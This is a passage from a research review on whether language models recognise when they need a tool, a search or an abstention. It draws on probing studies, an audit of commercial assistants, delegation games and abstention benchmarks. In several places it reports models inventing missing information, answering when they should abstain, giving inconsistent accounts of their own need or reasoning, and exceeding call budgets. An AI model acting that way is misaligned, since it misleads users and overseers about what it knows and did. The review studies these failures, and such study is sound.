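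The definition also leaves out what the tool would add. Under the payoff rule given earlier, a model should answer directly when p ≥ q − c/(B + L), where q is how often the tool leads to a right answer and c is how much a call subtracts from the payoff. A calculator hardly ever fails and its c is very small, so using one on a problem the model gets right 99% of the time may be sensible, even though that call will usually count as needless based on the ten runs.

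In longer tasks, researchers have to define need for each call instead of each question. *AdaVDR* (2026), a method for training agents that research questions about videos, counts a call as necessary if it retrieves useful information that the model can't recover without it. Building this measure into training raised the share of necessary calls on one benchmark from 54.6% to 76.2%.

### Needless and missed calls

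After measuring need, Cheng and colleagues gave the same four models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A mismatch is either a call the model didn't need or a needed call it didn't make. The table is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Task | Needed the tool | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatches |
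|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 14.5% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 20.9% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 40.6% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 52.1% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 26.3% | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 31.3% | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 27.9% | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
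| Llama-3.2-3B | TruthfulQA | 27.2% | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

In the first row, Qwen3-8B failed at least once on 578 of the 4,000 arithmetic problems. With a calculator available, it called the tool on 438 of those and didn't call it on the other 140. It had solved the remaining 3,422 problems every time, but it still called the calculator on 1,526 of them. The mismatches total 140 + 1,526 = 1,666, or 41.7% of the problems. More than three-quarters of its calls were unnecessary, and it failed to call the calculator on about a quarter of the problems where it needed to.

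On TruthfulQA the same model had the opposite problem, with 146 missed calls and 108 needless ones. A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain both results.

The models' choices were only loosely related to need, and Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator more often when it didn't need it than when it did. A model that never called a tool would choose wrongly only on the questions where it needed one, so its mismatch rate would be the figure in the "Needed the tool" column. In seven of the eight rows, that figure is lower than the model's actual mismatch rate. But the mismatch rate counts missed calls and unnecessary calls equally, so never calling is still a poor policy wherever a wrong answer is much worse than a wasted call.

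Larger models can show the same weak link between needing a tool and calling one. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) divided grade-school maths problems by whether a model solved them without tools in at least four of eight attempts. They then counted tool calls per problem in several commercial models, all since superseded. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.86 calls on the problems it could usually solve and 0.88 on the others. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 and 0.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.44 and 0.33, so it called tools less often on the problems it was less able to solve without them.

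### Reading need from the activations

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models make these mistakes because their activations contain no sign of need. They trained probes to predict need at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses, even when one label is much more common than the other. On arithmetic, the score passed 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers in most of the models. On TruthfulQA, it passed 0.4 in far fewer places, mainly near the end of the question in the two Llama models.

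A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same contrast. Probes for need reached a score of 0.4 at 86% of the positions tested on arithmetic but at only 40% on TruthfulQA. Probes for whether the model would call the tool reached that score at 90% or more of positions on both tasks.

The difference between the tasks probably comes from what is visible in the question. A long sum with many brackets looks hard, and any model that can process it must represent its length and its operators. The wording of a question about a popular misconception doesn't show whether the model has learned that misconception.

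The difficulty of a task is very easy to see in When2Tool, the benchmark on which Sun and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Its 18 simulated environments test whether a model can compute something, knows a fact, or can follow a procedure without losing track, and each has three levels of difficulty. For example, the arithmetic ranges from 20 + 20 to numbers in the trillions, and the factual questions from the capital of France to facts about invented places and events. Across six models, accuracy without tools averaged 69% on easy tasks, 54% on medium ones and 16% on hard ones.

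The difficulty levels are the same for every model, but Sun and colleagues labelled a task as needing a tool only if the model being probed failed it without one. This matters because Qwen3-1.7B got only 37% of the easy tasks right without tools, so many of its calls on them were needed. A probe could still learn these labels largely from surface features, such as the length of the numbers. In the factual environments, a familiarity signal would often be enough to predict the labels, because the hard questions are about things that don't exist.

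Two checks suggest that the probes detect more than the built-in levels of difficulty. Within a single level, they still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, although each level mixes many kinds of task, and the kind of task may itself be a clue. For the second check, Sun and colleagues trained another probe just to separate easy tasks from hard ones, then used each probe to control Qwen3-4B's calls. At one setting, the need probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, while the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

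On six sets of ordinary factual questions, the need probe's AUROC for Qwen3-4B was only 0.64 to 0.84, even after the probe was retrained on each set. The results from When2Tool and TruthfulQA are therefore more alike than they appear from the main figures. In both studies, need is easy to detect when the prompt shows how hard the task is, and harder otherwise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) described an earlier method, MeCo, in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*. They asked models to say whether they needed a tool using a fixed label, "Yes" or "No", followed by a short explanation. They built a probe from activations under contrasting prompts, which told the model to show either strong or weak awareness of its own abilities. MeCo applies this probe to the first word of the reply and uses separate thresholds for "Yes" and "No" to decide whether to trust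 the model's answer.

On questions about whether to search, MeCo raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 63% to 76%. But the test contrasted common facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, with recent news, so the right choice was nearly the same for every model. Fitting a threshold to the probability of "Yes" was nearly as accurate, at 75%. MeCo had a clearer advantage on Metatool, a set of requests that may or may not need a tool. There it raised the same model's accuracy from 58.3% to 74.0%, while the fitted threshold reached 62.7%. All these figures measure what the model said it needed, and Li and colleagues did not test whether it then made the call.

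### Where the errors arise

If a model's internal sign that it needs a tool controls whether it calls one, a probe for need and a probe for calling should give the activations similar weights. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, and its weights define a direction. Cheng and colleagues compared the directions for need and calling by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the Qwen models on arithmetic, the directions were partly aligned in the middle layers but nearly at right angles at the last token in the late layers, where the model chooses its next token. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

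The right angle between the probes' directions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The probes were also trained to predict two things that were only loosely related in the models' behaviour, so there was little reason for them to end up with the same direction. The right angle may just reflect the same mismatches in behaviour.

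Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by following each question through Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They checked whether the probe at the last token and layer correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, and whether the model then acted in line with that prediction. In most of the mismatches, the probe was right and the model did the opposite, often when the probe's prediction was close to 0 or 1. They call this the knowing-doing gap.

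The traced questions seem to have included some that the probe was trained on, which would make the sign of need look more accurate than it is. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using questions the probe had not seen. They forced the model to begin a tool call whenever the probe predicted need, and blocked the call otherwise.

| Model | Task | Mismatches, model's own choice | Mismatches, following the probe | Reduction |
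|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

The signal is usable. In every row, following the probe also gave fewer mismatches than never calling a tool would. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether the models' answers became more accurate.

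These figures also set a minimum on the share of errors that arise between the sign and the call. When the model has to follow the probe, the only mismatches left are the probe's own mistakes, which came to 9.4% of problems for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. The model's own choices were mismatched on 41.6% of problems. Even if all the probe's mistakes fell on those problems, the probe would still have been right on 32.2 of the 41.6 points, or 77%. The last column gives this minimum. On arithmetic, most errors arose after the sign of need. On TruthfulQA the minimum is 35% or 45%, so an inaccurate sign could account for more than half of the mismatches.

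### Prompting, reasoning and Probe&Prefill

The simplest way to reduce needless calls is to ask the model to make fewer. Sun and colleagues tried prompts that ranged from requiring tools to forbidding them. When a prompt described tools as expensive, Qwen3-14B made about 0.5 fewer calls per task at every difficulty level. Its accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points on easy tasks and by 27.3 on hard ones. The prompt had discouraged tool calls in general, including on tasks where the model needed them.

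Next they asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This helped Qwen3-14B. Combined with the same warning about expense, it saved almost as many calls as the warning alone and cut the overall loss of accuracy from 16.3 points to 8.2. But it badly hurt both Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model wrote that it was going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call. This failure to act on a stated decision may come more from trouble with the format of a call than from trouble judging need.

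The paper's method, Probe&Prefill, reads the need probe at the end of the prompt and uses the result to choose the first sentence of the model's reply. That sentence is either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that the task needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and may ignore that sentence.

Averaged over six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The project page by Sun and colleagues still lists the reduction in calls as 48%, apparently because the method saved 0.48 calls per task. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2, and the four Qwen models ranged from a loss of about 4 points to almost no change.

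Llama-3.3-70B largely ignored the sentence and made nearly the same number of calls at every threshold. Sun and colleagues could control its calls by forcing it to start either a tool call or a final answer. But at the middle threshold, its accuracy was 56.0% with this method and 88.3% with the sentence. One likely reason is that a model forced to give its final answer immediately can't work through the problem first.

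The probe did better than signals taken from the model's output. With about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy when the probe chose the opening sentence, 87.1% when the choice depended on the model's probability of saying it couldn't solve the task alone, and 85.6% when it depended on the probability of starting a call. Training the model itself on 900 examples of good choices made its answers more accurate but didn't reduce its calls, and training on 6,000 examples didn't reduce them substantially either.

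Some of the reduction in searches on ordinary questions may have little to do with detecting need. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two facts, Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 over 250 questions, while accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But telling the model in the prompt that tool use was mandatory cut searches further, to 367, with no loss of accuracy. Without either method, the model made about three searches per question, so both may have worked mostly by stopping repeated searches.

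### Whether the model knows

Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need tools but fail to act on that knowledge. The probes can't establish this, because they were trained on the model's past successes and failures and may rely on information the model doesn't use. For example, a model's activations could record that a product has twelve digits without the model using that fact to estimate its chance of calculating the product correctly.

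Much of what a probe relies on can have little effect on what the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) showed this with a different kind of probe, one for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. It broke the probe down into separate features and removed different groups of them from the model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

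Neither of the two studies of tool need compared its probe with a classifier that uses only the text of the question. Cheng and colleagues did show that the direction for calling has a causal effect. Steering the models along it corrected 94 to 100% of mismatches in three of the four combinations of model and task. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, it stopped 97% of needless calls but induced only 66% of missed ones. They didn't steer along the direction for need, because they argue that no output faithfully shows what a model believes, and they describe that probe's result as correlational. They could still have steered along it and counted the calls. If the number of calls didn't change, that would suggest that the model doesn't use this sign of need to decide whether to call a tool.

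The models' own answers don't support the idea that they know when they need a tool, either. When Cheng and colleagues asked them whether a tool was necessary, the Matthews correlation between their yes-or-no answers and actual need was at most 0.23. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question. Asking also changed between 18% and 49% of the models' later decisions about whether to call a tool, compared with the decisions they made without being asked. A test based on stated need, like MeCo's, may therefore poorly predict what the same model does when given only the task.

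Better evidence of a gap between judgement and action comes from a setting where the models' own judgements were accurate. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned off-topic text. They asked each agent whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again. The agents judged a broken tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions, although it got 114 of them right when forced to answer at that point.

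An agent may judge a result useless and still reasonably expect the next search to work, so Zhang and colleagues also asked the agent to estimate its chance of success if it answered now and if it continued. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where it rated answering as more likely to succeed. The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Adding both facts made the smaller models answer more often, but mostly on their last action, so their stopping depended more on the deadline than on their judgement of the evidence.

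Zeng and colleagues argue the opposite, that models overuse tools because they misjudge what they know. They ran each maths problem 1,024 times without tools to measure a model's real chance of solving it. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem even where that chance was above 90%, and often made none where it was below 20%. But the study compared need with calls and didn't measure the model's own judgement of its need, so the results could come from a model that misjudges itself or from one that ignores a correct judgement. Both faults probably occur, and misjudgement probably matters more on factual questions than on arithmetic.

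### What else triggers a call

If need only weakly influences tool calls, other factors must decide many of them. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of a request can be enough to determine whether a model calls a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and kept the pairs in which the model called a tool for one request and replied in text to the other. They then averaged the difference in activations within these pairs to get a direction for calling tools. Removing this direction suppressed 93% of the model's calls on requests that contained no such verbs, and similar directions controlled calls in six other models.

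Gong and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. With the full prompt, the probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral request but 0.004 for one with a verb like "discuss". Without the instructions on how to format a tool call, the probability fell to almost zero. With only those instructions, it was close to 1 for both kinds of request. They conclude that the formatting instructions make calling the default for anything that looks like a task, and that certain wordings suppress it. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default until a familiar name suppresses it. They did not vary whether the model could do the task alone, so need might also affect whether it makes a call. But their results show how a model could make a call without estimating its own ability.

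Details irrelevant to the task can also affect whether a model calls a tool. *Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026), a small study of one DeepSeek model, used a task in which the model had to open a door with the right key. The prompt said which key worked, and an optional inspection tool only repeated that information, so the model never needed it. The model still inspected a key before opening the door in 14 of 48 runs, and in three of those it had already named the right key. When the same task followed a brief exchange about penguins being birds, it inspected a key in none of 48 runs. In a follow-up with two working keys, it inspected a key first in 9 of 12 runs when the inspection tool was listed first among the tools, and in 1 of 12 when it was listed second.

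The tendency to call by default may come from training. Zeng and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model only for right answers, its tool calls increased during training, eventually by 65%. Adding efficiency to the reward cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, without reducing accuracy. The payoff rule predicts something like this, because a reward that doesn't penalize calls sets c to zero. The best policy is then to call the tool whenever it improves the chance of a right answer, however slightly, and the reward doesn't discourage calls that make no difference to that chance.

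## How well searching and abstaining match what models know

A model that calls tools out of habit may still call them at the right times. Researchers can check this from the model's behavior alone. They give it some questions it should be able to answer without help and some it should not be able to, then compare its decision to answer, search or abstain with the correct one for each question. This method also works on commercial assistants, whose activations outsiders can't read.

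### An audit of commercial assistants

In October 2026, Pathirage and Srijomkwan published an audit of this kind with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were "inside" questions about widely known facts, and half were "outside" questions about facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025, which probably appeared after the models' training had ended. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Five commercial models answered every question once with their vendor's search tool available and once without it.

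Without search, every model got at least 98.5% of the inside questions right, so searching on them was unnecessary. The table shows what happened when search was available, for the three models whose results can be interpreted.

| Model | Searched on inside questions | Searched on outside questions | Abstained on outside questions without searching | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
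| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 47% | −0.51 | 0.80 |

The last two columns are the audit's summary scores, which both run from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the outside questions:

NAS = share searched and answered correctly − share not searched and abstained on, answered wrongly, or answered correctly for the wrong reason.

Searching and still failing counts as neither, because the search tool may be at fault. The Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the inside questions:

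KIS = share answered correctly for the right reason without searching − share searched or abstained on.

A model that always searched would have a KIS of −1, and a model that never searched could not have a NAS above 0.

GPT-5 mini, for example, searched and answered correctly on 77% of outside questions. On 3% it abstained or gave a wrong answer without searching, which gives 0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74. The reported score is 0.72 because another language model, used as a judge, rejected the reasons GPT-5 mini gave for a few correct answers. The judge affects KIS much more, and without it all three models score between 0.97 and 0.99. Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not compare the judge's decisions with people's, so the search rates are more informative than the scores.

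Mistral Small almost never abstained on inside questions, but it abstained on 90 of the 152 outside questions for which it didn't search. When it searched, it answered 38 of 39 outside questions correctly. It therefore seems to have detected many of the gaps in its knowledge without using search, which could have filled them. The prompt may have discouraged searching, since it limited searches to current information or obscure facts, but Grok 4 Fast searched despite receiving the same instruction.

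GPT-5 mini's results without a search tool are consistent with the payoff rule given earlier. It abstained on only half of the outside questions, although it searched on 92% of them when it had the tool. Without the tool, it was right on 72% of the outside questions it chose to answer, so answering them was reasonable unless wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. With the tool, it was right on 84% of the questions it searched for, so searching can be the better choice even when answering without it is reasonable.

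### Time cues in the question

After running the test, Pathirage and Srijomkwan checked which questions contained an explicit time cue, such as a year, "recent", "latest" or "today". They found one in 117 of the 200 outside questions (58.5%) but only one of the 200 inside questions (0.5%). A simple program that searched whenever it found such a cue would have searched at the same rates without estimating any model's knowledge.

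The models' searches followed these cues too.

| Model | Searched, outside questions with a time cue | Searched, outside questions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Questions without a cue accounted for 15 of GPT-5 mini's 17 missing searches and 19 of Grok 4 Fast's 20. Both models had a NAS below 0.6 on these questions and above 0.8 on questions with a cue.

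Cue words can't be the whole explanation, because both models still searched on more than three-quarters of the outside questions that had no cue word, compared with 1% of the inside questions. But the list of cue words was crude. One question, about when Monster Beverage's share price peaked "in the past year", is clearly about recent events but contains none of the listed words. Some of the searches that seem to show self-knowledge may therefore be responses to subtler hints like this one.

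Some of the missing searches may not have been mistakes, either. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 11 of the 17 questions it didn't search for, and Grok 4 Fast correctly answered 11 of 20. Random guessing would get a quarter right. The models may have searched less on questions without a cue partly because they could answer more of them.

The audit therefore shows that two products are good at recognising questions about recent news, but it gives much less evidence about whether they can recognise older facts they never learned. A model like Kazei's small Qwen model, which refused only recent questions and none of the obscure ones it got wrong, could do well on this test. Obscure facts from decades ago would test self-knowledge better, because nothing in the wording would suggest that the answer was too new.

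### Results that can't be interpreted

The other two products in the audit were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test program recorded a search whenever Gemini returned any response, so it counted all 400 of Gemini's runs as searches. Gemini's KIS of −1 results from this error and doesn't show that Gemini searched in every run.

The program recorded a search by Claude 3.5 Haiku on 64% of outside questions, but Haiku then abstained on 79 of those 124 questions. In 31 of these abstentions, Haiku mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date in its reason, as if it had never seen the search results. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that their own set-up caused this, because it limited Haiku's output to 100 tokens and used a separate call to extract its final choice.

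The results for the other three models also have limits. Each model answered each question only once per condition, and all the news came from two days. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and some of the answers are wrong. One question relies on a television premiere on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and then abstained on about 12% of the outside questions, and faults like this probably explain some of those cases. The audit also compares whole products, each with its own search engine, so differences between them may not come from the models.

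### Need, usefulness and cost

In the audit, whether a search was right depends on the date of the fact, which is the same for every model. Wu and colleagues instead measured what each model could do by running every task without the tool, with a compulsory call, and with the choice left to the model. A model needs the tool if its answer without it is not good enough, and the tool is useful if the compulsory call improves the answer. When the number of calls is limited, the model should use them where they improve its answers most.

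A model can need a tool and still not benefit from it. The small Llama 3.2 got all 1,000 very large multiplications wrong without a calculator. When given one, it called the calculator every time but still got every answer wrong, because it could not use the tool properly.

The newest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2026, had a different problem. The table compares its choices with the best choices in hindsight. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the percentages show how often each policy called the tool.

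| Task for GPT-5.5 | Never calling | Always calling | Its own choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing entities (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Questions based on chat logs (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Word problems with large numbers (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
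| Multiplication (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

On the first two tasks, GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong items, so it gained little or nothing from searching. On short factual questions, such as which country produces a certain tea, it searched 49% of the time, though searching improved only 11% of its answers. Always searching would have lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.57. It also made many needless calculator calls, but these matter less because a calculator is free and nearly always right.

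The best score in hindsight is an unrealistic target because it comes from picking the better of two answers after seeing both, which involves some luck. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so one of two answers will often be better even if the tool makes no difference. The models also had to work from short search snippets and keep their answers to 512 tokens, so a fuller search tool might have been more useful.

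Wu and colleagues measured perceived need by asking models whether they knew the answer or needed help, without describing a particular tool. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and it sometimes called a tool on questions where it had reported no need. Llama 3.2's reports had little connection with its tool calls. The reports also varied with small changes in how the researchers asked, which makes them a poor basis for deciding whether to call a tool.

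GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well and mostly called the tool when it reported needing it, but its searches were still not well chosen. In a version of the entity task that used the Perplexity search engine, searching improved 173 of 500 descriptions. GPT-OSS searched for 79 of those (46%) and for 65 of the other 327 (20%). It missed more than half of the useful searches, and 45% of the searches it made brought no improvement.

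The models also handled costs poorly. Wu and colleagues gave them a budget of $10,000 for the whole task and varied the price of a call. Most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still went over budget, even when the prompt stated how many calls they had left. None kept to the budget when they had to work out the remaining number themselves.

### Delegating to a teammate

A model may search because the question looks recent or because a search tool is available. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, removed both influences by offering a teammate instead of a tool. In this Delegate Game, the model is given a hard question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the number of correct answers from the two combined. The prompt includes an earlier round that shows how often the teammate is right. Delegating carries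 no penalty, so the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's.

Ackerman first tested 17 models, released between February 2024 and August 2025, on the same questions without a teammate. A model that can assess itself should delegate the questions it got wrong in that test and keep the ones it got right. But a model could also do this by noticing that a question is long or comes from a difficult field. Ackerman therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely delegation followed the model's earlier results after allowing for such surface features. It is 1 if the two match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

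Many models scored significantly above 0, but the highest value for any model on any of the four sets of questions was 0.3. Part of the reason is that a right answer in the first test may have been a lucky guess. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly across the options. With this measure, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally scored higher on both measures, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

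Surface features often predicted delegation as well as the models' own confidence did. One was the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. A model that relies on this estimate is judging whether the question is hard for people, which may differ from whether it is hard for the model. Some features were misleading. Several models delegated a larger share of questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. People make similar mistakes when they rely on how familiar a question seems, but here the misleading cue is apparent difficulty.

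A model that judges its own knowledge well should score higher with a teammate than either would alone, because it can answer the questions it knows and pass the rest to the teammate. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so, beating the better of the two solo scores by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on short factual ones.

A model can judge well which questions it is likely to get right and still do poorly in the game because it delegates too often or too rarely. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The models showed the same pattern when they had no teammate and could pass instead. They therefore seem to have a general bias towards answering or not answering, which a developer could correct by moving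 the confidence threshold for answering.

Question format can also hide self-assessment. In the interim report, eight of 11 models gained accuracy from delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions without options. Yet the correlation between delegation and earlier correctness was similar in both formats, reaching at most 0.32 before adjusting for surface features. The gains differed partly because models sometimes change their answers between the first test and the game. A model that switches to a guess has about a one in four chance of being right when there are four options, but almost none when it has to produce the answer.

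Ackerman also tested whether models can anticipate which answer they would give. The prompt shows a question the model has answered before, without its answer, and asks for a different answer because the first was wrong. The model therefore has to work out what it would have said. In a control version, the prompt says only that the earlier answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed only about half as many as they should have. The models that did best at this were not those that did best at delegating. A model may therefore have some sense of whether it can answer without being able to tell what its answer will be, which Ackerman compares to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

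### Benchmarks for abstention

When no tool or teammate is available, a model can either answer or abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, some of which call for abstaining. Those questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, involve outdated information, concern a matter of opinion or leave out a necessary detail. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise also counts as abstaining.

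Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstaining on one set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. A language model classified responses as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may come from labeling errors.

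Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason with the models they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where it made the models more accurate on answerable questions. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Often the model invented the information missing from a question and then answered using it.

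The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that training rewards definite answers too much. A system prompt describing when to abstain made the models abstain on more of the questions that called for it, but not on many more answerable ones, so part of the problem was that they did not abstain unless prompted.

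These results need careful interpretation because Kirichenko and colleagues tested models that newer ones have long replaced, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The benchmark also mostly tests something other than self-assessment. A model can recognise that the dog's weight is missing without estimating what it knows, and searching the web wouldn't find the weight. Only some of the questions, such as those about events after training, depend on the limits of the model's knowledge. On one set of such questions, the more accurate models tended to abstain less, so knowing more did not make them better at recognising when their knowledge was outdated.

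### Figures for models released in 2026

Results for recent models show that the model that recalls the most facts is not necessarily the best at abstaining when it lacks an answer. Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index when Anthropic released it in 2026. This test, by the company Artificial Analysis, rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. The model also recalled the most facts of any tested. But *Behold Mythos!* reports that it came only 15th on the test's non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer.

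An invented example with 100 questions shows how this can happen.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 29% |

Model A knows twice as much as Model B and scores higher if each wrong answer cancels out a right one. But when A doesn't know the answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while B usually abstains. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is four points each, A scores 60 − 120 = −60 and B scores 30 − 80 = −50.

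According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, another of its 2026 models, abstains slightly less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools, and gives more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. If that score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, it gained slightly more wrong answers than right ones. That would be a small loss if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and a larger loss if it does more.

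OpenAI also reported an improvement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Next Web (2026) gives its hallucination rate as 4.2%, down from 12.2%. A fall like this could mean that a model knows more, abstains more or makes better use of tools. Readers can tell these apart only if the developer publishes how often the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and abstained, with and without search.

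None of these figures measures calibration in the strict sense, because none of them uses the model's probabilities.

### Confidence in words, probabilities and actions

Asking a model how confident it is takes the least effort and works with any product, but the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. Cheng and colleagues found that models' stated need for a tool can be a poor guide to their actual need. Models' explanations can also be unreliable. Ackerman found that the unprompted explanations Claude Opus 4.1 often gave for its choices in the Delegate Game contradicted one another.

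Answer probabilities don't require the model to describe itself, but many companies don't release them. They are also hard to use when the same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "the Arms Trade Treaty" and "the ATT". Reasoning models usually give nearly all the probability to one option by the time they choose it, so the probabilities hardly distinguish a sound answer from a doubtful one. Even where probabilities were available in Ackerman's tests, their AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only between 0.5 and 0.75.

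Users experience an assistant's actions, so these are the most direct measure of whether it searches or abstains when it should. They are less useful for measuring confidence, because they also depend on the prompt, the cost of a call and the model's general tendencies. Mistral Small's searches alone would suggest that it missed most gaps in its knowledge, but its abstentions suggest that it detected many of them. OpenAI's models in the Delegate Game were almost always biased towards answering, whatever their probabilities.

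Results also differ on how much confidence matters. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's confidence affected its abstentions far more than the difficulty or wording of the question did. In Ackerman's game, surface cues often mattered as much as confidence or more. The difference may come from the tasks, since choosing a fifth option is simpler than comparing oneself with a teammate. The choice of cues may matter too, since Ackerman included the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer, which is closer to familiarity than any cue in the GPT-4o experiment.

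## When a question is familiar but the answer is not known

To tell whether a model relies on familiarity or on an estimate of how likely it is to succeed, researchers need questions where the two would lead to different decisions. The table lists four kinds of such questions and the error to expect on each from a model that relies on familiarity alone.

| Question | Example | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
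| A famous person and an obscure attribute | Marie Curie's shoe size | The model invents an answer |
| An invented name built from real ones | Where the "Delta Air train crash" happened | The model describes something that doesn't exist |
| A well-known fact that has changed | Who runs PayPal | The model gives the old answer |
| An obscure name and the one fact the model learned about it | The home town of a minor band | The model searches or declines needlessly |

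### Famous names and obscure attributes

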